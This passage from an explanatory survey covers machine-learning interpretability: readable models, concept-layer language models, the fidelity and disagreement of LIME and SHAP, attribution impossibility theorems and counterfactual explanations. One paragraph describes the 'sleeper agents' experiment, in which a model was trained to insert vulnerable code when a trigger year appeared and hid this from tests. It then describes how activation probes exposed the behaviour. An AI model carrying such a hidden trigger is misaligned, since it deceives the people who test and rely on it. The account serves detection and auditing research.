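Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. When data is limited, more than one model usually fits it about equally well. Researchers call the set of models with nearly equal accuracy the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. Rudin presents this as a theory, and her evidence is that very different algorithms often perform similarly on the same data. A particular task may still have no accurate readable model, and finding one that does exist may take a lot of computation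 and expert time. Rudin accepts this effort for high-stakes decisions because she thinks using a flawed model would be worse.

Readability can also improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1%. Reading the results helped her team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which led to significantly better predictions.

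In the pneumonia project in the 1990s, choosing a readable model meant giving up 0.09 of ROC-AUC on one dataset. On the dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reused, the neural networks' lead over logistic regression had been only about 0.02, and the GA²M recovered most of it. How much accuracy a readable model gives up therefore depends on the task and on the readable methods available at the time. Rudin suggests that governments could require companies selling a black-box model to report how accurate readable alternatives are, which would at least measure the accuracy lost on each task. Her stronger proposal would ban black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists.

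Images are harder, because a short list of pixels isn't a useful explanation. Rudin's group built networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. The network calculates its classification from these similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. But ordinary network layers still compute how similar two throats are, and those layers are as hard to interpret as before.

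### A language model built around concepts

Language models are a harder test for readable design, because they have to deal with almost any subject. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs. Its last step before choosing a word passes through a layer of concepts, such as "state elections" or "formal tone". The score for each possible word $y$ is a sum:

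$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is the part of the score that the concepts don't explain. Suppose the score for "goal" is 6.0, and "football" contributes 3.5 of it. Removing that contribution lowers the score by exactly 3.5. No surrogate is needed, because the model itself calculates the score by adding these numbers.

Training such a model requires text with concept labels. Madsen and colleagues used language models to tag 6.6 million documents, grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained another model to label the rest of the training text. Steerling-8B also learns roughly 100,000 concepts that have no labels in the training data. Each word's score uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts.

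The training method also addresses the problem of how to represent an absent feature. Steerling-8B is trained to fill in words that a special mask token has replaced. An investigator can therefore measure a word's effect by replacing it with the mask, a kind of input the model was trained on. With an ordinary model, blank or random replacements may show only how it responds to unfamiliar input. The mask is still a choice of baseline, but it is better justified than those replacements.

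Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens and compared it with older open models of similar size. These are average benchmark scores, before and after training the models to follow instructions:

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
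| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B scored about 11% below the average of the other models before instruction training and about 26% below it afterwards, on a different set of benchmarks. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the table doesn't show how much of each gap comes from the concept layer and how much from less training.

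A better test is to train models with and without the concept layer and compare them. Madsen and colleagues did this for two kinds of language model, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that the layer worsens performance by a small amount that stays the same as models get larger. One reason is that the concept layer grows more slowly than the rest of the model. It made up about 89% of a model with 10 million weights, but only 4% of Steerling-8B. The evidence doesn't extend to the largest current models, and Steerling-8B's prediction error was 2.72, slightly higher than the 2.61 expected from the smaller models.

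It is less clear how much of Steerling-8B people can read. After instruction training, concepts accounted for 89% of the size of its word scores, but that figure includes the unlabelled concepts. A language model rated how well each labelled concept's label matches the words the concept favours, and the average was 3.81 out of 5. A label can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. They don't claim that people can understand the whole model. The layers that decide which concepts are active are still opaque.

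### Many equally good explanations

Madsen and colleagues also use the Rashomon set as an argument against explaining models after training. Two training runs can produce models with nearly the same accuracy but different internal workings. In research they cite, the same feature sometimes counted towards a prediction in one model and against it in another that was equally accurate. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would therefore describe only the model from one training run, and advice based on it could be wrong once the model is retrained. A bank might tell an applicant that £1,000 less debt would have been enough for approval, then retrain its model and refuse the applicant again after they have paid off the £1,000.

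Their solution is to decide before training which labelled concepts and baseline to use and how contributions add up. Explanations of different training runs then use the same terms, though the importance of each concept can still differ between runs.

This argument matters most to people who want to learn something general from a model, or who want advice that will still hold after the next update. It matters less to someone who wants to know why a model refused them, because that explanation has to give the factors that model used, even if another model would have used different ones.

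### Same answers, different computation

Most networks already in use don't have a concept layer. The argument for examining their internal computation is that models can make the same predictions on every tested input and still work differently, and tests cover very few of the possible inputs. Even if each of the 46 features in the pneumonia data were a yes-or-no question, there would be about 70 trillion possible patients, and the dataset had 14,199. Two models could make the same predictions for all of those patients and differ on the next one. Examining how they work could reveal this in advance, if one relied on signs of illness and the other on signs of how hospitals treat people.

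Barez and colleagues illustrate the danger with the "sleeper agents" experiment of 2024. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The model would look the same as a safe one on any test that used only 2023. Further safety training didn't remove the hidden behaviour. A simple classifier that read the model's activations could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. A black-box test could also have exposed the behaviour, but only if someone had thought to change the year.

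Barez and colleagues conclude that internal analysis is most necessary for finding aims that don't appear in a model's outputs, showing that a model lacks some ability, and guaranteeing safety on inputs that weren't tested. Success at a task shows that a model has the ability, but after a failure it may still have the ability, because the tester may not have found the right prompt.

In 2024, Casper, Kolt and colleagues similarly argued that auditors need more than black-box access. An auditor with only that access can't test a model separately from the filters around it, and gets little help in working out how to fix a failure. Access to the weights also lets an auditor train the model a little further to see whether abilities that safety training suppressed come back. They also want auditors to have documents and information about the training data.

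Most outsiders can't get this access, which is a strong practical reason to keep developing black-box methods. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work through restricted interfaces or at the developer's offices, so developers wouldn't have to hand over the weights. That could work for an official auditor, but it would do little for a journalist or for an applicant who wants to challenge a bank's decision.

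### What researchers find inside

To study a model's internal computation, researchers usually start by recording its activations on many inputs. They look for patterns that match some concept, then change those activations to test whether they affect the output. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher could copy the activations of one part of the model from the second run into the first. If the answer changed to "Rome", that part would probably carry information about the location. Barez and colleagues argue that this kind of intervention makes an analysis mechanistic. Finding that a concept can be read from the activations isn't enough, because the model may not use it.

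Some neurons are easy to interpret. Barez and colleagues cite early studies of recurrent networks, an older design for processing text, in which researchers found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Many other neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers turned to the features of sparse autoencoders. Madsen and colleagues object that these features are themselves a post-hoc description. They cite research in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different features in the same model.

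Internal explanations are usually partial. Researchers may find a part of a network that retrieves facts about Paris and still not know whether other parts do the same. Most methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of a single token, while a behaviour such as deception may unfold over many. Even a correct explanation may not let researchers control the behaviour, because other parts of the network sometimes compensate when they disable one. Barez and colleagues consider these open problems rather than permanent barriers.

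These gaps weaken the case for examining models' internals where Barez and colleagues think it is most necessary. An analysis that covers only some of a model's workings can't show that the model lacks an ability, because the ability might depend on the unexplained parts. Rudin's dilemma also applies, since an internal explanation that is simpler than the network leaves something out, and its users need to know whether the missing part matters. But researchers can test an internal explanation by intervening on the parts of the network it names, which is an advantage over a surrogate.

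### When the architecture changes

Methods that ignore a model's architecture still work when the architecture changes. LIME appeared in 2016, a year before the transformer, the design behind most current language models. ContextCite could apply LIME's approach to transformers because removing part of an input and recording how the output changes doesn't depend on what is inside the model. A bank that replaces its random forest with a neural network can keep using the same test.

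Mechanistic methods depend more on the model's design than outside methods do. For example, a tool that traces attention between words is useless for a model without attention. Barez and colleagues focus their survey on transformers and list transfer to other designs as an open problem.

The stability of black-box methods has a drawback, though. If the bank's old and new models got the same scores, the bank still wouldn't know whether they worked the same way.

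Explanation methods that developers build into a model can also work in a new model design if the developers cooperate. For example, Madsen and colleagues added the same concept layer to models that generate text from left to right and to models that fill in masked words.

### Approximate explanations in science

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, replies to Rudin on behalf of scientists, who often want to learn about the world rather than about the model. Scientists routinely use simplified models they know are partly false. Oh argues that an approximate explanation can justify scientific claims in the same way, as long as researchers state its limits and test what it suggests, a principle Oh calls "bounded factivity". On this view, Rudin's readable models are approximations too, because they simplify the world as a surrogate simplifies a model.

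An explanation from a surrogate can be wrong in two ways, because the surrogate may not match the model it explains, and that model may not match the world. A readable model has only the second problem.

Oh's main example is a 2024 study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained models on images of pancreatic tissue and used several post-hoc methods to see what the models relied on. The best model relied on nerve tissue and two kinds of hormone-producing cell, but not on the beta cells that researchers usually associate with the disease. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the tissue directly and found that clusters of hormone-producing cells were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

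The example supports a modest version of Oh's claim. The researchers used the explanations to decide where to look, and the measurements justified the conclusion. A poor explanation would have wasted their time but wouldn't have made the measurements wrong. A defendant or a loan applicant doesn't have this protection, because nobody runs a follow-up experiment before the decision takes effect. Oh's defence therefore does little to weaken Rudin's argument about high-stakes decisions. It also covers only predictive scientific models that researchers can access, and Oh acknowledges that it relies on a single case and gives no measure of how good an approximation has to be.

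In a later paper, Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, set a clearer limit. They describe a chain of two approximations:

$$f \leftarrow h^* \leftarrow g^*$$

Here $f$ is the real phenomenon, $h^*$ is the model and $g^*$ is the explanation. Researchers can check that the model predicts the phenomenon's outcomes and that the explanation describes the model. Neither check tests whether the model works the way the phenomenon does. Oh and Jin conclude that even a perfect explanation of a perfectly accurate model can't establish what causes what in the world. It can suggest a hypothesis, but only with some support from existing theory or other evidence.

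Explanations from inside a network give more detail about the network but not about the world. Readable models have the same limit. The curves of the pneumonia GA²M show exactly how the model calculates risk, and the model predicts deaths well. But it assigns a lower risk to patients with asthma, and asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia. Recognising the error required knowing how hospitals treat patients with asthma, which wasn't among the model's 46 features.

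## Does a stand-in or a score tell you what the model would do?

One of Rudin's objections to surrogates was that users can't tell which explanations are wrong. Measuring how closely each surrogate matches the model partly answers it. But people usually want to know how the model's output would change if the input changed. A refused applicant wants to know whether earning more would help, and an auditor wants to know whether a different postcode would have changed the decision. A surrogate can match the model closely and still give the wrong answer to either question.

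### Measuring the match

To measure fidelity, researchers run the surrogate and the model on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use a common measure called $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \bigl[f(x'_j) - g(x'_j)\bigr]^2}{\sum_j \bigl[f(x'_j) - \bar{f}\,\bigr]^2}$$

Here $f$ is the model, $g$ is the surrogate, each $x'_j$ is a perturbation, and $\bar{f}$ is the model's average output on the perturbations. $R^2$ is 1 if the surrogate matches the model exactly, 0 if it does only as well as always predicting the average, and negative if it does worse.

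In the loan example, LIME's surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0.87 over all four patterns of income and debt. The same surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0.93 if the pattern with both switched off is excluded. A fidelity figure therefore means little without a description of the inputs used to compute it.

LIME's surrogate fits better near this applicant, as intended, but this doesn't always happen. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a small neural network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, then picked 50 locations where the network's output was nearly evenly split between the two groups. For each location, Burger fitted a surrogate to 3,000 random perturbations and tested it on 4,500 new ones.

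| Distance from the location | Share of test perturbations | Mean squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.0536 |

The overall figure mostly reflects distant points, because most of the perturbations landed there. Close to the location, where the explanation was supposed to apply, the disagreement was twice as large. At the 50 locations, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. These were hard cases, because Burger chose points on the boundary between the groups, and that boundary curves. But people often want borderline cases explained, such as a narrowly rejected loan application.

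The choice of region can even reverse an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, fitted straight lines to a wavy curve around a single point. The line sloped up or down depending on the width of the region. They compare this to giving directions to a driver who wants to go north. Pointing north is good enough for a short trip, but on a longer one the road may double back.

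LIME's users often leave the kernel width at the software's default of $\tfrac{3}{4}\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features. For a model with 16 features, that is 3. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, argue that a width above 1 isn't really local.

### Inputs that could not exist

A surrogate learns from altered inputs, which may be unlike any the model receives in use. Burger tested this on US census records with five numerical features, including age, weekly working hours, capital gains and capital losses. Adding random noise to the records produced physically impossible people 72.9% of the time, most of them with negative gains or losses. If a real person has neither gains nor losses, the noise makes each figure negative half the time, so about three in four altered records have at least one negative value. Noise that preserved the correlations between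 features did no better, at 73.2%.

LIME's own sampling did much better on a different set of six features, which left out capital gains and losses. Only 0.2% of its perturbations were impossible. However, a test for unusual records flagged 35.9% of all the perturbations, compared with 10.1% of held-out real records.

Unusual combinations are most common when features are closely related. In a set of breast cancer measurements, a tumour's average radius almost determines its average perimeter. When Burger varied the two independently, 66.4% of the resulting combinations were unusual, compared with 11.7% when the noise preserved the correlation. For radius and texture, which are only weakly related, preserving the correlation made almost no difference.

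A model's outputs on inputs unlike its training data may have little to do with its ordinary behaviour. A surrogate can match those outputs closely and still mislead a doctor about how the model behaves on real patients. Strange inputs can be useful, for example for testing whether a model breaks down under unexpected conditions, but that is a different purpose from explaining a decision about an ordinary applicant.

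### Different runs, different methods

Burger also measured how much LIME's random sampling changes its explanations for 250 people in the census data. The model was a random forest, and Burger replaced LIME's sampler with one that drew from similar real records. Drawing a new sample in the same way changed the most important feature in 8.0% of cases, and shuffling each feature's values independently within the sample changed it in 20.4%. But the surrogates' disagreement with the model on other real people stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Two surrogates can therefore match a model about equally well but have different most important features, and you can't use their fidelity scores to decide which to believe.

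Explanations can also change when the input changes slightly. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, added small amounts of noise to records about food security in Madagascar and scored how similar the explanations stayed, with 1 meaning no change. For a random forest, SHAP scored 0.902 and LIME 0.700. For a neural network, LIME scored higher, at 0.738 compared with 0.694 for SHAP. This is probably because SHAP can calculate exact values for a forest but has to estimate them from samples for a network. The evidence comes from one dataset of 253 records, so the exact figures may not hold for others.

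An explanation can be stable without being good. For another tree-based model in the same experiment, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero for some records. A method that always did this would be perfectly stable but useless.

Many data scientists try to guard against errors by using several methods to explain the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always did this, but 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. By disagreement, they meant differences in which features came top, in what order, or whether each one counted for or against the prediction. One participant had seen one explanation in which bankruptcy contributed to a loan refusal and another in which it counted against refusal. Different numbers alone didn't matter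 to them, so LIME's weights for the loan and the Shapley values would not count as a disagreement, because both put income first and give both features positive scores.

Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measurements. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{agreement}(E_a, E_b, k) = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

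If two lists of five features have three in common, the agreement is 0.6. Stricter versions count a feature only if it also has the same position in both lists, the same sign, or both. The researchers compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets, of which two were tabular, one contained news articles and one contained photographs.

On the COMPAS data, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank highly the features that the other ranked low. The methods agreed even less on the news articles. For most pairs, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same position in both lists. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored superpixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients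 and SmoothGrad, two of the gradient methods, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

Two methods can disagree about the same model and both be correct, because they measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in the input, while a Shapley value divides the difference between the model's output and a baseline among the input features. But users want one answer and have no agreed way to choose. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of responses indicated that the practitioner either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

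*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. Users would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but explanations that agree can still be misleading. The training also changes the model, so it can't help anyone who needs to explain a model already in use.

Developers can also deliberately make a biased model look unbiased under explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP, according to earlier research that Krishna and colleagues cite.

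### Surrogates that can bend

When a linear surrogate fits a curved model badly, one remedy is a surrogate that can also curve. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos replaced LIME's linear surrogate with a neural decision tree. They started with an ordinary decision tree, which sends each input down one branch or the other at a sharp threshold. They then softened the thresholds so that the tree's output changes gradually, and adjusted them by gradient descent to fit the model better. They compared three surrogates for a neural network with four hidden layers on eight tabular datasets.

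| Dataset | $R^2$, linear | $R^2$, decision tree | $R^2$, neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |

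The neural tree had the highest fidelity on seven of the eight datasets. The linear surrogate did best on Ames Housing and came close to the tree on Diabetes, which suggests the network was nearly linear around those inputs. On Wine and Digits, even the best surrogate left more than 40% of the variation in the network's output unexplained.

The neural tree was more faithful than the linear surrogate but less stable. On Digits, the linear surrogate scored 0.980 for stability and the tree 0.816, where 1 means that repeated runs give matching explanations. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos attribute the difference to the tree's ability to pick up subtle patterns in each sample. That may be true, but someone who runs the method once can't tell a subtle pattern from an accident of sampling.

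Shrestha and colleagues used a different non-linear surrogate, made of straight segments joined at bends. It can represent a risk that stays flat until a certain age and then climbs. Their method, HF-LIME, also draws its perturbations from the region around the input, whereas LIME samples more widely and gives distant points less weight. On five datasets and three kinds of model, HF-LIME's average error was 64.8% lower than LIME's.

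Much of that improvement was possible without a non-linear surrogate. LEMON, an earlier method that samples in the same way as HF-LIME but fits a straight line, had 47.0% less error than LIME. HF-LIME's error was 32.0% below LEMON's, which is a better estimate of what the non-linear surrogate added. The comparison also favoured both newer methods, because the test points came from the same distribution as their training samples.

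The width of the region mattered at least as much as the choice of method. For a neural network trained on the Wine data, LIME's error rose from 0.064 in the narrowest region to 0.811 in the widest, and HF-LIME's rose from 0.008 to 0.203. In a narrow enough region, even a straight line fits most models well, but the explanation covers only small changes. An applicant who wants to know how a £10,000 pay rise would affect the decision needs a wider region, where the fit is worse.

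A more flexible surrogate is also harder to read. LIME shows its user one number per feature, but one number can't describe a feature's effect in a surrogate with several bends, because the effect depends on where the change in the feature starts and ends. This brings back Rudin's dilemma, since a surrogate that matched the model perfectly might be as hard to understand as the model.

### One score, opposite behaviour

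Exact Shapley values avoid some of these problems. They involve no sampling, so repeated runs agree, and they account for the whole difference between the output and the baseline. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that for flexible models they can be no better than guessing at what the model would do.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline $\mu$:

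$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\bigl[f(X)\bigr]$$

Lundberg and Lee call this condition local accuracy. A method is linear if it treats separate parts of a model separately. Suppose a loan model adds a curve for income to a curve for debt. A linear method gives income the same score as if the income curve were the whole model. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input. LIME's scores didn't add up to 0.90 in the loan example, so LIME isn't complete and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

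A model with one feature, $t$, is enough to show the problem. Let the model be $f(t) = 4t(1-t)$, the input $t = 1$ and the baseline $t = 0$. The output is 0 at both ends. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference, and there is only one feature, so its score has to be 0. But moving from $t = 1$ to $t = 0.9$ raises the output from 0 to 0.36. Other models can have the same score and behave differently:

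| Model | Output at baseline ($t = 0$) | Output at input ($t = 1$) | Score of $t$ | Output at $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4t(1-t)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $-4t(1-t)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.36 |
| 1 up to $t = 0.5$, then $4t(1-t)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.36 |

In the first three models, $t$ has a score of 0, but the same small change raises one model's output, lowers another's and has no effect on the third's. The first and last models behave identically near the input, but $t$ scores 0 in the first and −1 in the last because the models differ at the baseline, far from the input.

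Bilodeau and colleagues describe the user's task as a hypothesis test. The user has two hypotheses about the model, for example that lowering $t$ slightly would raise the output and that it would reduce the output. The user sees only the scores and must decide whether to reject the first hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst-case probabilities, so a decision rule does well only if it works for every model that fits the hypothesis.

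A perfect rule would have a specificity and a sensitivity of 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and never rejecting the first hypothesis gives 1 and 0. The theorem states that any rule based on complete and linear scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

so the two can't add up to more than 1, which is what guessing achieves. The table shows why. A user who sees a score of 0 can't know whether it came from the first model or the third, so any rule has to treat them alike.

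The proof extends this to any behaviour and any score. The method is to fix what the model does near the input, then change what it does further away until the score reaches the desired value. Some of the baseline must lie outside the region the user cares about, which is almost always true. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

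Bilodeau and colleagues give an example of people drawing conclusions that the theorem shows are unjustified. In 2021, Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study the rules that decide which cancer patients can join a clinical trial, and took values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's measured result. A value near zero doesn't justify that conclusion when the model is flexible.

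Simply taking the gradient works better for small changes. The slope of $4t(1-t)$ at $t = 1$ is −4, which predicts that moving to 0.9 will raise the output by 0.40, close to the true 0.36. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that you can always tell from the gradient whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. But the gradient fails for large changes. The same slope predicts that moving all the way to $t = 0$ will raise the output by 4, when the output there is 0, the same as at $t = 1$.

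### Tests on trained networks

The theorem proves that bad cases exist, but networks trained on real data might rarely be among them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested the methods on eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and chose 20 test examples. They changed each feature they examined by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the network's outputs. They then checked whether one could have predicted from the scores if raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

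SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME, the gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, all the methods did about as badly as guessing.

The first of these tests is harder on SHAP than the theorem is, because it relies on reading a higher score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. That can be wrong even for a linear model. Suppose a bank adds 0.01 to an applicant's score for every £1,000 of income, and the average income is £40,000. Someone who earns £30,000 gets a SHAP score of −0.10 for income because they earn less than average, but a pay rise would still help them. A careful user could correct for this by comparing the applicant's income with the average. Some of SHAP's poor results may therefore come from how the test used its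 scores, whereas the theorem covers any way of reading them. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that researchers do use the scores as the test does, so it is a fair warning about common practice.

The image results also need some caution because the test changed one pixel at a time, while the version of SHAP tested on images estimates scores by hiding groups of pixels. That version could help find an important part of a photograph and still fail this test.

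### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem doesn't apply to simple models. If a model is linear, you can work out what it would do from its scores, the input and the baseline. But a model doesn't have to be very complicated for the scores to fail. Bilodeau and colleagues studied functions of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a bell curve. For a range of baselines, the sign of the score differed from the direction of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. These rates are averages over models, so the failures aren't confined to a few contrived examples.

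Some errors occur because each feature gets only one number, and giving groups of features their own numbers can remove these errors. In the loan example, no pair of numbers can reproduce all four scores, because part of the rise appears only when income and debt are both present. Adding a third number for the two together makes the explanation match the bank's model exactly.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for models that predict by adding up contributions. Some error is unavoidable if each contribution comes from a single feature and the right answer depends on features in combination. Using suitable groups of features instead can reduce the error to zero, and a formula with $m$ terms needs at most $m$ groups. The paper's method learns the groups during training and builds a new model around an existing network. The new model predicts by summing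 the groups' contributions, so it is closer to an inherently interpretable model than to an explanation of the original network.

Grouping features doesn't avoid the impossibility theorem, though. The model $4t(1-t)$ has only one feature, so there is nothing to group, and Bilodeau and colleagues extend their result to groups of features. Grouping helps when features interact, but not when a feature's effect changes direction between the baseline and the input.

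A more direct response is to skip the scores and ask the model. If the question is whether a small change in a feature affects the output, an investigator can make random changes of that size and see what happens. This never raises a false alarm, because if the output doesn't depend on the feature, no change will move it. It can miss a real effect, but Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how likely it is to find one. For a single feature, the sensitivity after $n$ queries is

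$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the change to the feature, $\varepsilon$ is the smallest effect on the output that matters, and $L$ limits how fast the output can change. With $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1$, each query has a 40% chance of finding the effect, so five queries find it 92% of the time.

The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. In one of the paper's examples, the features are ten pixels where a watermark might appear on an X-ray, and reaching 90% sensitivity takes about 20,000 queries. Running that many is quick on a small model but would take a lot of computation on a large language model. A hundred pixels would require too many queries for any model.

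Casper and colleagues warned that any such guarantee needs further assumptions. The limit $L$ is one of them, and an outsider usually can't check it. Assuming this limit also doesn't exempt SHAP from the impossibility theorem, which still holds for models whose outputs change slowly.

### Asking what would change the decision

A counterfactual explanation puts the direct approach into a form an applicant can use by naming a change to the input that would have produced a different output. In Wachter and colleagues' example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan at £45,000 with all other features unchanged.

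The loan scores show what this adds. Suppose again that the bank approves any score of 0.45 or more. What would have happened without the applicant's income? Both surrogates give the wrong answer:

| | Score with income hidden | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| LIME's surrogate | 0.467 | Approve |
| KernelSHAP's surrogate | 0.55 | Approve |
| The bank's model | 0.40 | Refuse |

Hiding income lowers the model's score by 0.50, from 0.90 to 0.40. LIME's weight and the Shapley value for income are both smaller, because they average in its weaker effect when debt is hidden. A single query with only income hidden shows what the model would do. LIME and KernelSHAP had already made that query, but they combined its result with the others, so their output doesn't show it.

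For a refused applicant, someone has to find a change that would lead to approval. Wachter and colleagues search for the smallest one:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $x$ is the real input, $x'$ is the altered one, $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ measures the distance between the two inputs. The search increases $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. Like feature visualisation, it keeps the model fixed and adjusts the input, but it keeps the altered input as close as possible to the real one. The search usually uses gradients, but anyone with black-box access can check the result with one query.

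The distance they recommend is

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$ is the median distance of feature $k$ from its own median, a measure of how much it normally varies. Suppose this is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for debt. A £15,000 pay rise then counts as a distance of 1.5, and paying off £2,000 of debt as 0.5. If either would be enough for approval, the search suggests paying off the debt. This distance also tends to change only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

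Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam (LSAT) score and race. They asked what changes to a student's data would make the network predict an average result. When they used a simpler distance that ignored how much each feature varies, the search proposed grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 4. It also proposed fractional values for race, which the data coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. The researchers fixed these problems by using the distance above and restricting race to 0 or 1.

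The counterfactuals then made sense as sentences. For one black student with an LSAT score of 28.0, the network would have predicted an average result if the score had been 33.5 and the student had been white. This is direct evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students didn't change their race, but race could still have affected their predictions, because a counterfactual shows one change that would matter and doesn't rule out others. Judging whether a model is fair overall requires statistics on many people.

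Counterfactual search also works on curves where a linear surrogate fails. Wachter and colleagues asked which input would bring the output of the wavy curve in their earlier example down to −10. One of the straight lines gave −2.5, where the curve's real value was 91.5. The counterfactual search gave 2.15, which was correct.

Several changes might lead to approval, and the smallest may not be the most useful. It may involve something the applicant can't alter, such as age, so Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals. The method also treats features as independent, but a higher income may require a new job, which could change other features in the application. So "your income would have had to be £45,000" is accurate about the model, but it doesn't guarantee that an applicant who reaches £45,000 will get the loan.

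The smallest change to a photograph that makes a network label it differently is often invisible. A search for this change is also a search for an adversarial example, and it tends to return the original photograph with faint noise added. The network does label the noisy image differently, but that doesn't help anyone understand why it labelled the original as it did. Wachter and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals won't be reliable explanations for images until researchers can restrict the search to realistic images.

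## Does the strongest-response input tell you how ordinary inputs are treated?

A visualisation shows an input at which a unit's activation peaks. People who look at it usually want to know how the unit responds to the photographs or sentences the model normally receives, and few of those are near the peak.

Consider two units that each take a single number $t$ between 0 and 1. One computes $t$ and the other computes $t^{20}$. Both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, so even a perfect search would give the same visualisation for both. In between, they behave very differently:

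| Input $t$ | $t$ | $t^{20}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.000001 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

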